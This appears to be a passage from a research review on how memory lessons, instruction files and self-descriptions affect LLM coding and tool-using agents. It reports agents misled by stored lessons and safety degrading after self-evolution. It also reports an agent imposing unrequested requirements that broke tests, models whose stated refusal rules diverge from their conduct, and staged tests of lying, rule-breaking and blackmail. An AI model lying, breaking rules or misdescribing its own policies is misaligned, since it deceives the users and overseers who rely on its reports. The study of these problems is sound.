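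Better evidence comes from comparing different sets of lessons in the same agent. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on DeepSeek V4 Flash several kinds of memory, all built from the same earlier runs. Across eight groups of tasks, the agent averaged 79.5 points with no memory, 80.3 with ExpeL and 81.7 with ReasoningBank. It averaged 87.0 with lessons that each state what to do, when the advice applies and which run it came from. On unfamiliar crafting tasks from the game Minecraft, it scored 56.3 with no memory, 51.0 with ExpeL's rules and 73.0 with the more explicit lessons, although the last score varied a lot between trials. These scores should have been closer together if any text under a heading helped equally. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of content, because the agent saw all of the explicit lessons at once but only a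 selection from ReasoningBank, and there was no placebo text. Still, it suggests that the weak effect in ReasoningBank comes partly from how its lessons are written.

Lee and colleagues also built WikiTrace, a system that links each lesson to the full record behind it, which the agent can open. WikiTrace raised the average from 87.0 to 90.2, which fits the finding that raw experience contains information the lessons leave out.

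For the second cause, Zhao and colleagues measured how strongly the model's output depends on each part of its input. They divided the input to ExpeL agents into the system's instructions, the lessons, the records and the current attempt so far. Their method starts from integrated gradients, a family of techniques for attributing an output to parts of the input. Because long inputs made the full calculation expensive, they used an approximation:

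score(s) = (1/|s|) Σ_{i in s} ‖∂L/∂e_i‖

Here, s is one part of the input, and |s| is its length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. e_i is the list of numbers that represents token i inside the model, and L measures how improbable the output is according to the model. The derivative is how much L would change if those numbers changed very slightly. If a part has a low score, small changes to the numbers representing its tokens would have little effect on the output.

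The lessons scored low throughout the Qwen3 models, the records scored moderately and steadily, and the current attempt scored highest in the later layers. These scores agree with the results of the edits but don't explain them very well. The researchers calculated them only for the input just before the agent's last action. A lesson about where to look for a lamp would matter at the first step of a household task, but by the last step the agent may only have to switch the lamp on. The derivative also describes only tiny changes. A model might be insensitive to a slight shift in the word "never" and still act very differently if the lesson said "always". The analysis does support the claim that the words of the lessons have little influence on the final action.

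When the researchers emptied the lessons, the score for that part of the input rose in the model's early and middle layers, then faded in the deeper ones. Perhaps the heading alone affects the model's processing, but an effect that fades before the output is weak evidence that the heading improves the agent's work.

The third cause has the most direct test. Zhao and colleagues gave ExpeL agents 100 questions from each of 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. The scores below are the percentages of answers that exactly matched the expected one.

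| Stored experience | 2Wiki, Qwen3-32B | MuSiQue, Qwen3-32B | 2Wiki, Qwen3-14B | MuSiQue, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 62 | 48 | 60 | 37 |
| Records emptied | 65 | 43 | 58 | 42 |
| Records shuffled | 63 | 46 | 55 | 42 |
| Records irrelevant | 63 | 47 | 60 | 41 |
| Lessons emptied | 63 | 47 | 60 | 34 |
| Lessons corrupted | 64 | 44 | 58 | 44 |
| Lessons irrelevant | 65 | 45 | 59 | 40 |
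| Lessons as filler | 64 | 45 | 56 | 44 |

No edit lowered a score by more than 5 points, and two edits to the lessons raised one score by 7. With 100 questions per cell, chance would produce changes of that size. Even the raw records made no visible difference here, so the tasks probably leave little for stored experience to add. This explanation fits the factual questions but not ReasoningBank on WebArena, where removing the lessons lowered success.

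### When success stays level and conduct changes

An agent with damaged lessons may get the same average score as before and still act differently. If a lesson helps it solve some tasks but makes it fail others, the gains and losses can cancel out in the average.

Lee and colleagues measure the two separately. Let B be the agent's usual result on a task without memory and M its result with memory, where 1 means success and 0 means failure:

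Gain = P(M = 1 | B = 0)

Regression = P(M = 0 | B = 1)

An agent's lessons can change which tasks it solves without changing its score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent without memory solves 80 out of 100 tasks. Its lessons then make it fail eight of those 80 but solve eight of the other 20, so it still scores 80. Someone who replaced the lessons with filler and saw 80 again would wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored them.

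In some cases from Zhao and colleagues' own results, lessons apparently misled the agent. They collected WebArena tasks that the agent completed without lessons but failed with them, and sorted the failures into three kinds: getting distracted from the goal, relying on a pattern that didn't fit the page, and jumping to a conclusion. Distraction made up 61% to 87% of these failures in two Qwen3 models, depending on the group of tasks. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, jumping to a conclusion accounted for half of these failures on the map tasks.

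In one example, a user asked what refund to expect for an order canceled in 2022. The agent with lessons went to the order history and, in its reasoning, cited "Memory Item 3" as a reason not to open an order when the total is already visible. It reported $2,126.32 for an order from October 2022. Without lessons, the agent opened a different canceled order, read the details and reported $365.42. The accompanying evaluation marks the first answer wrong and the second right. This grading is doubtful because another example in the same appendix dates the $365.42 order to May 17, 2023. Whichever answer was right, the agent with lessons skipped a step that the agent without them took. If grading errors like this also affected the success rates, they would make real differences between the arms harder to detect.

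Two runs can differ by chance. When Lee and colleagues reran their agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks that it usually solved. They then examined 355 cases in which the agent failed with memory on a task that it had solved in all three runs without it. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared each failed run with a successful one and located the point where they diverged. It traced 52% of the failures to a stored item that the agent had followed and found no link to memory in the rest.

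That analysis included two systems that Zhao and colleagues had tested, ExpeL and ReasoningBank. The judge linked 49 of ExpeL's 101 failures to memory, and 37 of ReasoningBank's 78. One ExpeL rule stated that a household task was finished once the object stood beside a lit lamp, although the run behind the rule contradicted it. With that rule in memory, the agent failed a task it normally solved. If the false rule caused the failure, its content must have affected the agent. This evidence is limited because the judge inferred causes from transcripts. Deleting the suspect item and rerunning the task several times would test whether it caused the failure.

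An agent's behavior can also change in ways that a success rate doesn't measure. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found that even experience from harmless tasks can make agents less safe in high-risk situations. They attribute this to the experience's focus on getting tasks done.

The edits to lessons therefore show only that what the lessons say adds little to average success on these benchmarks. Agents may still follow them. Testing this would require counting, for example, how often an agent looks up an exact name when given a lesson that advises it, a placebo lesson and a lesson that advises against it.

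### Copying past executions

Two other experiments measured something closer to behavior, and both found that stored text influenced it. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the stored text is a record of the agent's past executions. When a new task closely resembles the task in a retrieved record, the agent's output often closely resembles the output in that record, a pattern the paper calls experience-following.

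The resemblance alone could arise without imitation, because a model given two similar tasks will often produce similar outputs whether or not it has seen the first one. But Xiong and colleagues also varied which records the system added and deleted, and found that the quality of the stored records affected later performance. Errors in old records compounded over time, and some executions that looked correct were poor guides for later tasks. Together with the 30-point loss that irrelevant records caused in ALFWorld, these findings make it likely that agents imitate what they retrieve.

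Imitating a record is different from obeying a policy. An agent can copy the commands in a record with small changes, but it has to interpret a lesson and apply it. This difference may explain much of the gap between raw and condensed experience.

### Outdated notes and fresh reasoning

Short notes can also steer an agent, at least when they bear directly on its next action. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) built a small file system in which an agent has to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. Occasionally a background event switches a file's lock, and the agent is told which file changed but not whether it is now locked. The full history stays in the input, so the agent can always work out whether a file is locked.

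The notes were the agent's own earlier replies, with statements such as "beta.log is unlocked". They described the state of a file and were only a few turns old, so they weren't standing policies. But the experimenters could keep or remove the notes while leaving all observations and commands in place, and they recorded what the agent did next.

One experiment used 75 points at which a note correctly described a file as unlocked, then added an event that locked the file, which made the note outdated. When Qwen3-8B had to act without reasoning first, it tried to move the locked file in 10 of the 75 cases without its notes and in 31 with them, an increase of 28 percentage points. Where a note correctly described a file as locked, however, keeping the notes cut attempts to move it from 19 to 3.

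Fresh reasoning made the agent much more responsive to a lock change. Mouseli and Moayedi measured how far the agent's choice to move the file shifted in the right direction after the change, on a scale where 0 means no net shift and 1 means a complete one. With the notes present, reasoning raised the score from 0.07 to 0.33 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.11 to 0.31 for the newer Qwen3.5-9B. Even with reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 21 of 75 cases, and in all 21 the file's lock had already changed at least once before. In a further test, numbering the announcements so that the model could tell them apart cut such errors from 26 to 13.

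The content of the fresh reasoning also mattered, because dots of the same length didn't reduce violations. Mouseli and Moayedi then took pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 cases when it used its own reasoning, but moved it in 43 of them when given reasoning written for the unlocked version. With the reasoning held fixed, changing the history altered the decision in at most two cases.

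Differences in reasoning and specificity may explain why notes had strong effects and lessons had weak ones. The agents in Zhao and colleagues' WebArena examples wrote out their thoughts before each action, and those thoughts may have overridden general advice from earlier tasks. The notes in the file system had their largest effect when the agent didn't reason and the note concerned the file it was about to move. This explanation remains a hypothesis because it relies on a comparison across different models and tasks. An experimenter could test it by giving the same agent specific and general lessons, with and without reasoning before each step.

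Specific and accurate text wasn't always enough, however. When the experimenters placed a correct table of every lock right before the command, Qwen3-8B still broke the rule in 32% of its attempts to move or delete a file, compared with 49% without the table and 6% with its own reasoning. It often moved files that the table listed as locked. Among the notes, sentences with action words reduced violations more than sentences that only gave a lock's state, most clearly in Qwen3.5-9B. A model may need text that connects a fact to what it should do, even when the fact is already in its prompt.

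## When do written rules change what coding and tool-using agents do?

Rules in a project's instruction file are direct instructions to the agent, and coding agents mostly follow them. But agents solve about as many tasks without these rules, so compliance and task success need separate measures.

### More testing but no more solved tasks

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. They tested four combinations of coding agent and model, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on two sets of programming tasks. The first set had 300 tasks from SWE-bench, which takes real problem reports from popular Python projects and checks the agent's repair with tests it hasn't seen. None of these projects had an instruction file, so each agent wrote one using its own setup command. The second set had 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects. On these tasks,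 they compared having no file, a file the agent wrote, and the file the project's developers had written.

The agents' own files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the first set (p = 0.87) and 2 points on the second (p = 0.37), while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points (p = 0.21). Chance could easily produce any of these differences. The success rate was higher with the developers' files than with the agents' own (p = 0.038), so the contents of a file may matter somewhat for success. The agents also cost 20% to 23% more to run with their own files, since they ran more tests and searched and read more of the code.

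Agents generally did what the files recommended. They used uv, a program that installs Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Part of that gap may come from differences between projects, because a project whose file mentions uv is probably set up for it. But agents also used project-specific tools more after the researchers added a file to the same project, and differences between projects can't explain that increase.

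Most of the files include an overview of the code, but agents still took about as many steps as before to reach a file that needed changing. GPT-5.1 mini took more, partly because it kept searching for and rereading an instruction file that was already in its input.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found the same split between behavior and success in a smaller experiment with Claude Code and Codex. The 17 tasks came from three Python projects whose developers had written an AGENTS.md. The agent either had no file, had the whole file in its instructions, or could open pages of project notes on demand. Across the three conditions, Claude Code passed 53% to 56% of its attempts and Codex 53% to 59%. Most tasks were so easy or so hard for an agent that it always passed or always failed, and Khatri's simulation showed that the experiment would have detected a true difference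 of 30 points only 57% of the time. The result therefore rules out very little by itself, though it agrees with that of the larger experiment.

Khatri also read the failures that came closest to passing. In one, the task required the agent to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a refusal. The agent had the facts it needed about the project but chose the wrong design. If most failures are like this, a file of project conventions can't do much to prevent them.

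One of the three files, which warned that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes, did change how Claude Code worked. Claude Code ran the full set 3.67 times per attempt without the warning and 2.44 times with it, and its average time fell from about 45 minutes to 34. Khatri noticed this only after the fact and in a handful of tasks, so the result is tentative and needs further testing.

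Automatically generated rules can have similar effects. *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that writes and revises coding rules. Its rules did not change the share of problems solved, which was 50.2% with or without them, but in one comparison they shortened the average program from 8.5 lines to 5.7.

### Random rules and chosen rules

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, reported a larger gain in success, but random rules raised success as much as carefully chosen ones. They collected 679 rule files that developers had shared on GitHub, containing 25,532 usable rules, and ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 more than 5,000 times. To choose the tasks, they had Claude Code try each problem in a checked set of 500 SWE-bench problems three times without rules. They kept 58 that it had solved once or twice, so that rules could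 either help or hurt.

| Rule file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Best-practice rules that the researchers wrote | 63.8% |
| Three files drawn at random from GitHub | 63.8% |
| The most popular files | 60.3% |
| The most popular files with their sentences shuffled | 56.9% |
| Files for the same kind of programming | 56.9% |
| Files for a different kind of programming | 58.6% |
| Only files originally in the CLAUDE.md format | 56.9% |

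The gain of 13.8 points means eight more tasks solved out of 58. If rules make no difference to the other 442 problems, as the researchers' screening suggests, they would raise the score on all 500 by only 1.6 points. Gloaguen and colleagues found a similar gain of 2.4 points with developers' files, which they couldn't distinguish from chance.

Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern as priming, meaning that any organized text about good coding makes the model work more carefully, largely regardless of which rules it contains. If so, the presence of rules increases success and their specific content has about zero effect, as with agents' condensed lessons.

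But the presence effect may not be real. No single comparison with the no-rules condition reached the usual threshold for significance. The researchers rely instead on all seven kinds of file doing better than no file, which would happen less than 1% of the time if each were equally likely to do better or worse. That calculation treats the seven comparisons as independent, but they all share one baseline, Claude Code's single pass without rules. If the agent happened to do badly on that pass, every file would look helpful. That may well have happened, because in the second experiment the same agent solved 60.3% of the same tasks without rules. Compared with that figure, two of the seven files did better, one did the same and four did worse.

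Even if the gain is real, the experiment doesn't show that content is irrelevant. The random files also contained coding rules, about 38 usable ones each on average. Three of them together probably included some generally good advice, and the curated file may have helped through the same advice. Shuffling sentences also changes a list of rules only slightly, since "run the tests before committing" means the same on line 3 as on line 30. A proper placebo would be orderly text of the same length with no coding advice. Zhang and colleagues propose a different test for future work, comparing a full file with one sentence such as "follow best practices". *Cortex* (2026), which describes a system for testing and pruning agents' rules, cites the study as a reason to include a placebo when testing a rule.

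### Prohibitions and directives

Another experiment in *Guardrails Beat Guidance* tested Claude Code on 35 tasks. The researchers wrote 18 rules and tested the agent with all of them, then with each rule left out in turn. The success rate with the full set was 65.7%. Removing any of three prohibitions lowered it: "do not refactor unrelated code" by 20 percentage points, a rule against new dependencies (outside packages that the code needs) by 8.6, and a rule against modifying unrelated files by 5.7. Removing any of four directives raised it by 8.6 to 14.3 points: read the test files, follow the code style, handle edge cases, and preserve compatibility with older versions. The researchers advise developers to write what an agent must not do and to be wary of telling it what to do.

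With 35 tasks, a difference of 5.7 points is two tasks and 8.6 points is three. Only the refactoring rule had a statistically significant effect by itself, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this effect would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing 18 rules. The other 11 rules, including two prohibitions, made no difference larger than the researchers' 5-point threshold. With a 10-point threshold, the pattern is no longer significant.

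Adding rules one at a time gave different results from removing them one at a time. The researchers took 17 tasks that Claude Code usually solved and gave it a single rule each time. The rule against new dependencies had seemed helpful as part of the set, but alone it was among the three worst, with four of the 17 tasks failing. Most of those failures may be noise, because Claude Code failed two of the 17 when it tried them again without any rule. Rules may also interact. In one pair, the first rule alone lowered success by 17 points, but adding the second brought it back to the level without rules.

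The advice about refactoring may be sound for the narrower reason that SWE-bench tasks are mostly small repairs, and an agent that rewrites neighboring code risks breaking a test used for scoring. The same ban on unrelated changes might harm a project that wants its code cleaned up.

One of the 18 rules told Claude Code to run the existing tests. Removing it did not change the success rate, but that doesn't show whether Claude Code then ran the tests less often.

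### A rule that no agent follows by accident

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, measured compliance directly. He wrote a rule telling Claude Code to begin the body of every new or changed function (a named block of code) with the comment "// @tracked". The stated reason was that an internal audit system needed the comment. A program can check each function for it. The experiment covered 1,650 sessions and 16,050 functions across two web projects and three Claude models.

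Without an instruction file, the agents wrote the comment "// @tracked" in none of 1,669 functions. With the rule at the top of a 250-line file, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in 67.7% of them. The rule's content therefore caused essentially all of the compliance. Adding a control with an unrelated instruction file would tell us little more, since text about other matters would not lead a model to write this comment.

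McMillan then varied four features of the file, with these results for Sonnet 4.6 on the main project:

| Feature | Versions | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Place of the rule in a 250-line file | Top, a quarter down, middle, three quarters down, bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of instruction files | One, two, four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
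| Contrary rule in a second file | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of the four had a detectable effect. A Bayesian analysis gave positive evidence that length and the contrary rule have no effect, or a very small one, within these ranges. For place and number of files, the data rule out differences above about 6 points but not smaller ones.

Surprisingly, compliance with the first file's rule didn't fall at all when a second file prohibited any comments inside functions except documentation. The original rule was still there, so this result doesn't show the effect of reversing a rule. Wording may also have affected the result, because the original rule specified an exact comment and used the word "MUST", while the contrary rule stated a general preference for clean code.

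The task and the model mattered more than the layout of the file. Compliance was 71.3% when Sonnet 4.6 built a new dashboard page and 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar. Under the same conditions, Sonnet complied in 67.7% of functions and Claude Opus 4.6 in 54.9%. After taking the task into account, McMillan found no detectable link between compliance and the share of the project's tests that the finished code passed, as one would expect, since the required comment does nothing when the program runs.

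Real project files mostly contain rules that an agent might follow anyway. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish following a rule from doing the same thing by default. They surveyed rules in public projects, rewrote them and added others with a model's help, then placed them in 60 coding tasks. For some rules, they ran the task without the rule to see what models do by default; for others, they judged the default themselves. Twelve models complied with 72.1% to 85.9% of all the rules, but with 66.1% to 78.6% of those that went against the default. Each model's compliance was 3.6 to 7.4 points lower on the rules that went against the default.

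Even the lower figures are high. If an agent rarely does something unprompted but does it two times in three when a rule says to, it is responding to the rule. The figures still aren't presence effects, because the researchers didn't subtract how often each model does the same thing without the rule, which may not be zero. Another model, GPT-5.2, was also involved in 86.8% of the verdicts, so some of them are probably wrong.

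### Compliance falls during a session

McMillan noticed in his data that agents complied less as they wrote more functions. The odds that a function carried the comment (the chance that it did divided by the chance that it didn't) fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function. An agent that starts at 80% compliance, for example, has odds of 4 to 1. Ten functions later, its odds would be 4 × 0.944¹⁰, or about 2.25 to 1, which is 69% compliance.

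No task followed that average curve closely. In the dashboard task, compliance in files that hold reusable parts of a page fell from 98% among the first three functions to 66% in the middle of the session and 14% near the end. In a task to add a login system, compliance in such files fell and then recovered. In sessions with any omission, the first typically occurred at the fourth function, and the agents still complied 55% of the time after it.

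McMillan hadn't planned this analysis, and the experiment didn't vary the number of functions while holding everything else fixed. The decline may have another cause, such as agents writing the more awkward functions later. But it also appeared on the second project and with Opus 4.6. Each session was a single uninterrupted run, so the rule stayed in the model's input throughout. The decline is therefore separate from the loss of rules when software summarizes a long conversation. A developer who found the comment in the first two functions and checked no further would overestimate how well the agent follows the rule.

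### When a rule competes with the code or the task

A rule's influence is easiest to see when something else in the input conflicts with it. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects and wrote instruction files that specified a different convention from the one in the existing code. For example, the file might specify the print command for messages when the code used a logging library. They then had Claude Code and Codex add a feature to each project.

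The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%, even when they noticed that the two disagreed. Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, giving the existing code precedence, and the agents followed the code in 91.4% of choices. An unrelated sentence could hardly have caused that 87-point increase, so the effect must come from the sentence's content. The share of tests passed also rose from 89.4% to 100%, because the agents stopped rewriting code that already worked.

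Xu and Wu attribute the file's influence to how text reaches the model. The file arrives as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output, which models are trained to give less authority. A small experiment by Huang and colleagues fits this explanation. When they put conflicting rules in different places, rules in the system's instructions, the project file and the user's request tended to prevail over rules in tool descriptions. A lesson that an agent retrieves through a tool might therefore have less influence than the same sentence in CLAUDE.md, though neither experiment tested stored lessons.

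A rule can also override the task itself. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) wrote a 278-word file of rules for small web services. Under one rule, the service had to require an idempotency key for requests that a client might send twice, such as payments. The key is an identifier that lets the service recognize a repeated request and avoid, for example, charging a card twice. Another rule told agents to implement exactly what each task asked. Dhuri didn't intend these rules to conflict, but they did because the tasks never asked for a key.

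Codex passed 99.0% of the hidden tests with no file and 67.7% with the rules. It had required the key in parts of the services whose tasks didn't mention one, so tests that sent requests without a key failed. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and an agent running a DeepSeek model followed the task, and their scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Dhuri also ran each agent with a neutral 280-word file that contained no checkable rule. Codex passed 100% of the tests with it, so the presence of a file can't explain the fall. The content of the rules lowered its success by about 32 points.

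Dhuri ran each combination once, on 12 projects for Codex, and the loss was concentrated in six of them. The cause is still fairly clear, because Codex mentioned the added requirement in its messages in all six. Its reading was defensible, since the rule in the file was to choose the strictest interpretation consistent with the task when a requirement was ambiguous. Codex scored lower because following that rule made it fail the tests.

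### Turning corrections into rules

People wrote most of the rules in these experiments in advance. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) instead studied rules that software derives from corrections during earlier work. Its test has 71 scenarios for two tool-using agents, a financial analyst and a customer support worker. In a typical scenario, the agent does a task about one company and receives a correction written by the researchers, such as to put "USD" next to amounts of money. In a new session, it gets a task about a different company. A GPT-4 judge then scores whether the agent applies the correction, with automatic checks for some requirements.

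With no stored text, the agent scored 10%. The researchers built five memory systems, each more elaborate than the last:

| System | What the agent receives | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| doc_naive | Pieces of past sessions that resemble the request | 55% |
| doc_chunk | Labeled pieces, plus figures on how often users corrected each action | 63% |
| hybrid_raw | Past decisions with the corrections linked to them, and another search at each tool call | 70% |
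| lucid_dc | The same, plus rules that a model writes from failed tool calls | 82% |
| forge_dc | Short rules that a model writes from corrections and failures, delivered when they apply | 95% |

The last system, forge_dc, groups related corrections and has Claude Sonnet 4 write a rule for each group, phrased as a command. The model also identifies when in the old session knowing the rule would have prevented the mistake. When the agent later reaches a similar moment, the software adds the rule to the agent's instructions before the next step. Rules about format go in at the start, because a rule like "put USD next to amounts" doesn't resemble any particular request, so a similarity search would miss it.

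The rise from 55% to 95% can't be credited to commands alone, because several features changed between one system and the next. The same two researchers also built the systems, the test and the scoring criteria. Nearly all of the step from 70% to 82% came from ten scenarios in which the agent had to learn from its own failed tool calls, where the score rose from 0% to 78%. The earlier systems had never extracted those lessons, so the gain came from having the information at all. The final step, to 95%, improved eight of the nine categories of scenario, but it combined changes in the rules' wording and timing with a method for settling conflicts between users.

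The amount of added text doesn't explain the result. forge_dc added an average of 159 tokens per request, while doc_naive added 1,705. For comparison, Vahdat and Vaezipoor also adapted two systems from other research groups that store procedures from past sessions. These added more than 1,200 tokens each and scored 34% and 49%. If adding any remembered text were enough, the systems that added more should have scored at least as well. forge_dc's advantage also held on five other models, where it scored between 93% and 97%.

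One comparison did change only a single feature, by adding a one-sentence reason to each rule. Compliance stayed the same or fell slightly on every model tested. The researchers suggest that a model given the reason sometimes makes its own assessment of the rule and rejects it. That could be desirable when the rule is bad, but it makes the agent less predictable to someone who has only read the rule.

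The earlier finding that full records matter more to agents than condensed lessons was about success. Vahdat and Vaezipoor instead scored whether the agent applied one particular correction. A short command states that correction directly, while in a long transcript the agent has to find it first.

### Which rules have a content effect

The clearest content effects came from rules that named a particular action, such as writing a certain comment, requiring a certain key, or preferring existing code. A model can't satisfy "write // @tracked" just by being careful. "Handle edge cases" is much less specific, and a capable agent probably tries to do that already. Specific rules also make a larger difference when they ask for something the agent wouldn't otherwise do, as a project's own conventions often do.

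Such rules are also easy to check, which complicates the comparison. *ContextCov* (2026) presents a program that turns instruction files into automatic checks, but the program still needs a language model to judge some rules about the overall design of the code. Researchers who want a reliable measure choose rules like McMillan's comment rule. A vague rule might change an agent's work in ways that nobody counts, so part of the association between checkable rules and large effects may come from what researchers can measure.

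Every rule shown to have an effect was either a command or a plain statement of what should take precedence. The evidence that commands work better than descriptions is weaker, because it comes mainly from *Decision Context*, where the agent read commands from one system and transcripts from another. No experiment here compared a command such as "Run the tests before you report a task as done" with a description such as "I always run the tests before I report a task as done." Someone who keeps the description in a character file can't assume that it works as well as the command.

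The rule also has to be in the input when the agent makes the choice, and even that may not be enough, since compliance fell in McMillan's sessions. Khatri's results with a warning about slow tests weakly suggest that timing matters. On that project, Claude Code ran the full tests 1.67 times per attempt when it could open a page containing the warning, and 2.44 times when the same page's text was always in its instructions. With so few tasks, chance could explain the difference.

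In these experiments, the specific rules also tended to be phrased as commands, easy to check and well timed, so it is unknown how much each feature contributed. An experimenter could use McMillan's comment rule to separate the effects of at least two features, command phrasing and timing. The rule could be phrased as a command in some sessions and as a self-description in others, and shown either once at the start or again before each function.

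## Do agents' statements about their own policies match their conduct?

A self-description such as "I always run the tests before I report a task as done" can be true or false, regardless of how it affects an agent that reads it. To check whether it is true, researchers ask a model how it behaves and observe what it does in a separate conversation that doesn't include its answer. They use separate conversations because models tend to stay consistent with what they have just said. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) warn in *Alignment Revisited* that asking for a principle and posing the test case in the same chat can bias the result.

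The separation also means the statement can't have caused the conduct, so any match between them must have another explanation, such as a common cause. In the studies below, the models produced the statements in answer to researchers' questions, and nobody stored them as standing policies.

### Refusal rules that models state for themselves

In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models from 2024 and 2025 for their rules on 45 kinds of harmful request. For each kind, the model answered five questions: whether it refuses by default, when it refuses, when it complies, whether the framing of a request matters, and what its policy is in one sentence. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the four models, then sorted the answers by type of rule. Under an absolute rule, the model refuses every request of that kind. A conditional rule has exceptions, for instance for education, and an adaptive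 rule also depends on how the user frames the request. Mittal left out answers that were too vague to test.

The scores are based on requests from SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 harmful requests with 9,000 variations, including slang, misspellings and translations. Mittal treated none of them as fitting a stated exception, so a model following any of the three types of rule should refuse them all. The consistency score is the share of these requests that the model refused. For example, GPT-4.1 stated that it always refuses requests for help with threats, but it refused only 72 of 207, a score of 0.348.

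| Model | Kinds of request it claimed always to refuse | Refused in original wording | Refused when varied | Overall consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 of 45 | 94% | 75% | 0.800 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 of 45 | 67% | 23% | 0.545 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 of 45 | 66% | 14% | 0.294 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 of 45 | 56% | 19% | 0.245 |

Llama claimed absolute refusal most often and refused the original requests least often, though four models are too few to establish a trend. All four claimed that they always refuse to give advice about poisoning animals, but their consistency ranged from 0.21 for Llama to 0.72 for o4-mini.

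The mismatch was widest for religious persuasion. DeepSeek and Llama stated that they always refuse to help with it, but their scores were 0.021 and 0.014. When asked for a Facebook post promoting Hinduism, DeepSeek wrote one. GPT-4.1 stated a rule with exceptions and complied with all ten requests, while o4-mini wouldn't describe its policy. Such posts are usually harmless, so the conduct seems more sensible than the stated rule. The questions may have produced the rule by asking for a "safety policy", which implied that the topic was dangerous. Mittal acknowledges that the questions may push models toward absolute claims.

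The scoring may also exaggerate some gaps. One request in the burglary category asked how to tell a neighbor that part of his yard belongs to the user, and a model could answer that and still refuse to help burglars. The software recognized refusals largely by phrases such as "I cannot", so it may have counted some refusals in other languages as compliance. The ranking is also uncertain because, in the cases Mittal describes in detail, each of GPT-4.1's adaptive rules was tested on only ten requests, apparently in the original wording, which models refused more often. But even in that wording, DeepSeek failed to refuse about a third of the requests and Llama 44%, although all their stated rules predicted refusal.

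### A true statement may fit any model

Even a perfect match between a model's statements and its conduct wouldn't show that the statements are about that model in particular. Suppose a coding agent says it usually runs the tests, and it does. If nearly all coding agents do, almost any of them could have given the same answer and been right.

In an experiment in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models stated a strong commitment to their rules in every run, then broke them under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. Their statements matched their conduct more than 90% of the time, but because the stated commitment was always strong, it couldn't be used to predict which runs would break the rules.

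Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared models' self-descriptions with predictions that didn't depend on which model was being tested. They used nine sets of tests, covering behavior such as lying under pressure, breaking an airline's customer service rules, and blackmail in staged scenarios. The nine models came from six companies and included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5.

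In one set, Blandfort and Pawar measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user insists on a different one, separately for subjects such as law or chemistry. In a fresh conversation, they asked the model how many times out of 100 it would change its answer in this situation. They then calculated the correlation r between the predicted and measured rates across subjects. This correlation is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the measured rates, 0 if there is no such relation, and negative if the model predicts high rates where its actual rates are low. Llama-3.3-70B answered 0% for every subject, and a model that gave the same answer throughout scored 0.

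The correlation ignores the overall level. A model that predicts 0%, 10% and 20% for three subjects and actually gives in 50%, 60% and 70% of the time would score a perfect 1. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also calculated the average error:

bias = (1/C) Σ (ŷ_i − y_i)

C is the number of subjects or other conditions, ŷ_i is the predicted rate in condition i, and y_i is the measured rate. In the example, the bias is −50 percentage points.

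The table shows average correlations with the target model's conduct over all nine sets:

| Basis for the prediction | Given a description of the situation | Given the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers about itself | +0.04 | +0.24 |
| Its answers about capable AI agents in general | +0.16 | +0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged | +0.10 | +0.35 |

Other models' measured conduct, with no questions asked of anyone, predicted the target model's conduct at +0.53.

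When models could see the test questions, they predicted their own conduct moderately well. But they did no better than when they were asked about AI agents in general, and the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is within chance. Other models' averaged answers were more accurate still, although averaging gives them an advantage by canceling some individual errors. A fairer comparison checks one model's answers against each model's conduct in turn. Those answers correlated at +0.27 with the model's own conduct and +0.25 with that of other models.

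The common-cause explanation holds that the same disposition shapes a model's conduct and its self-description. If that disposition were peculiar to one model, the description should fit that model clearly better than it fits others, and it barely does. A disposition that all the models share could still produce both. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text about them and repeat it in the first person. Such a description is true of a model to the extent that the model is typical. It might give a user a rough idea of what an agent will do, but it won't help someone choose between two agents, and it is most likely to be wrong about an unusual one.

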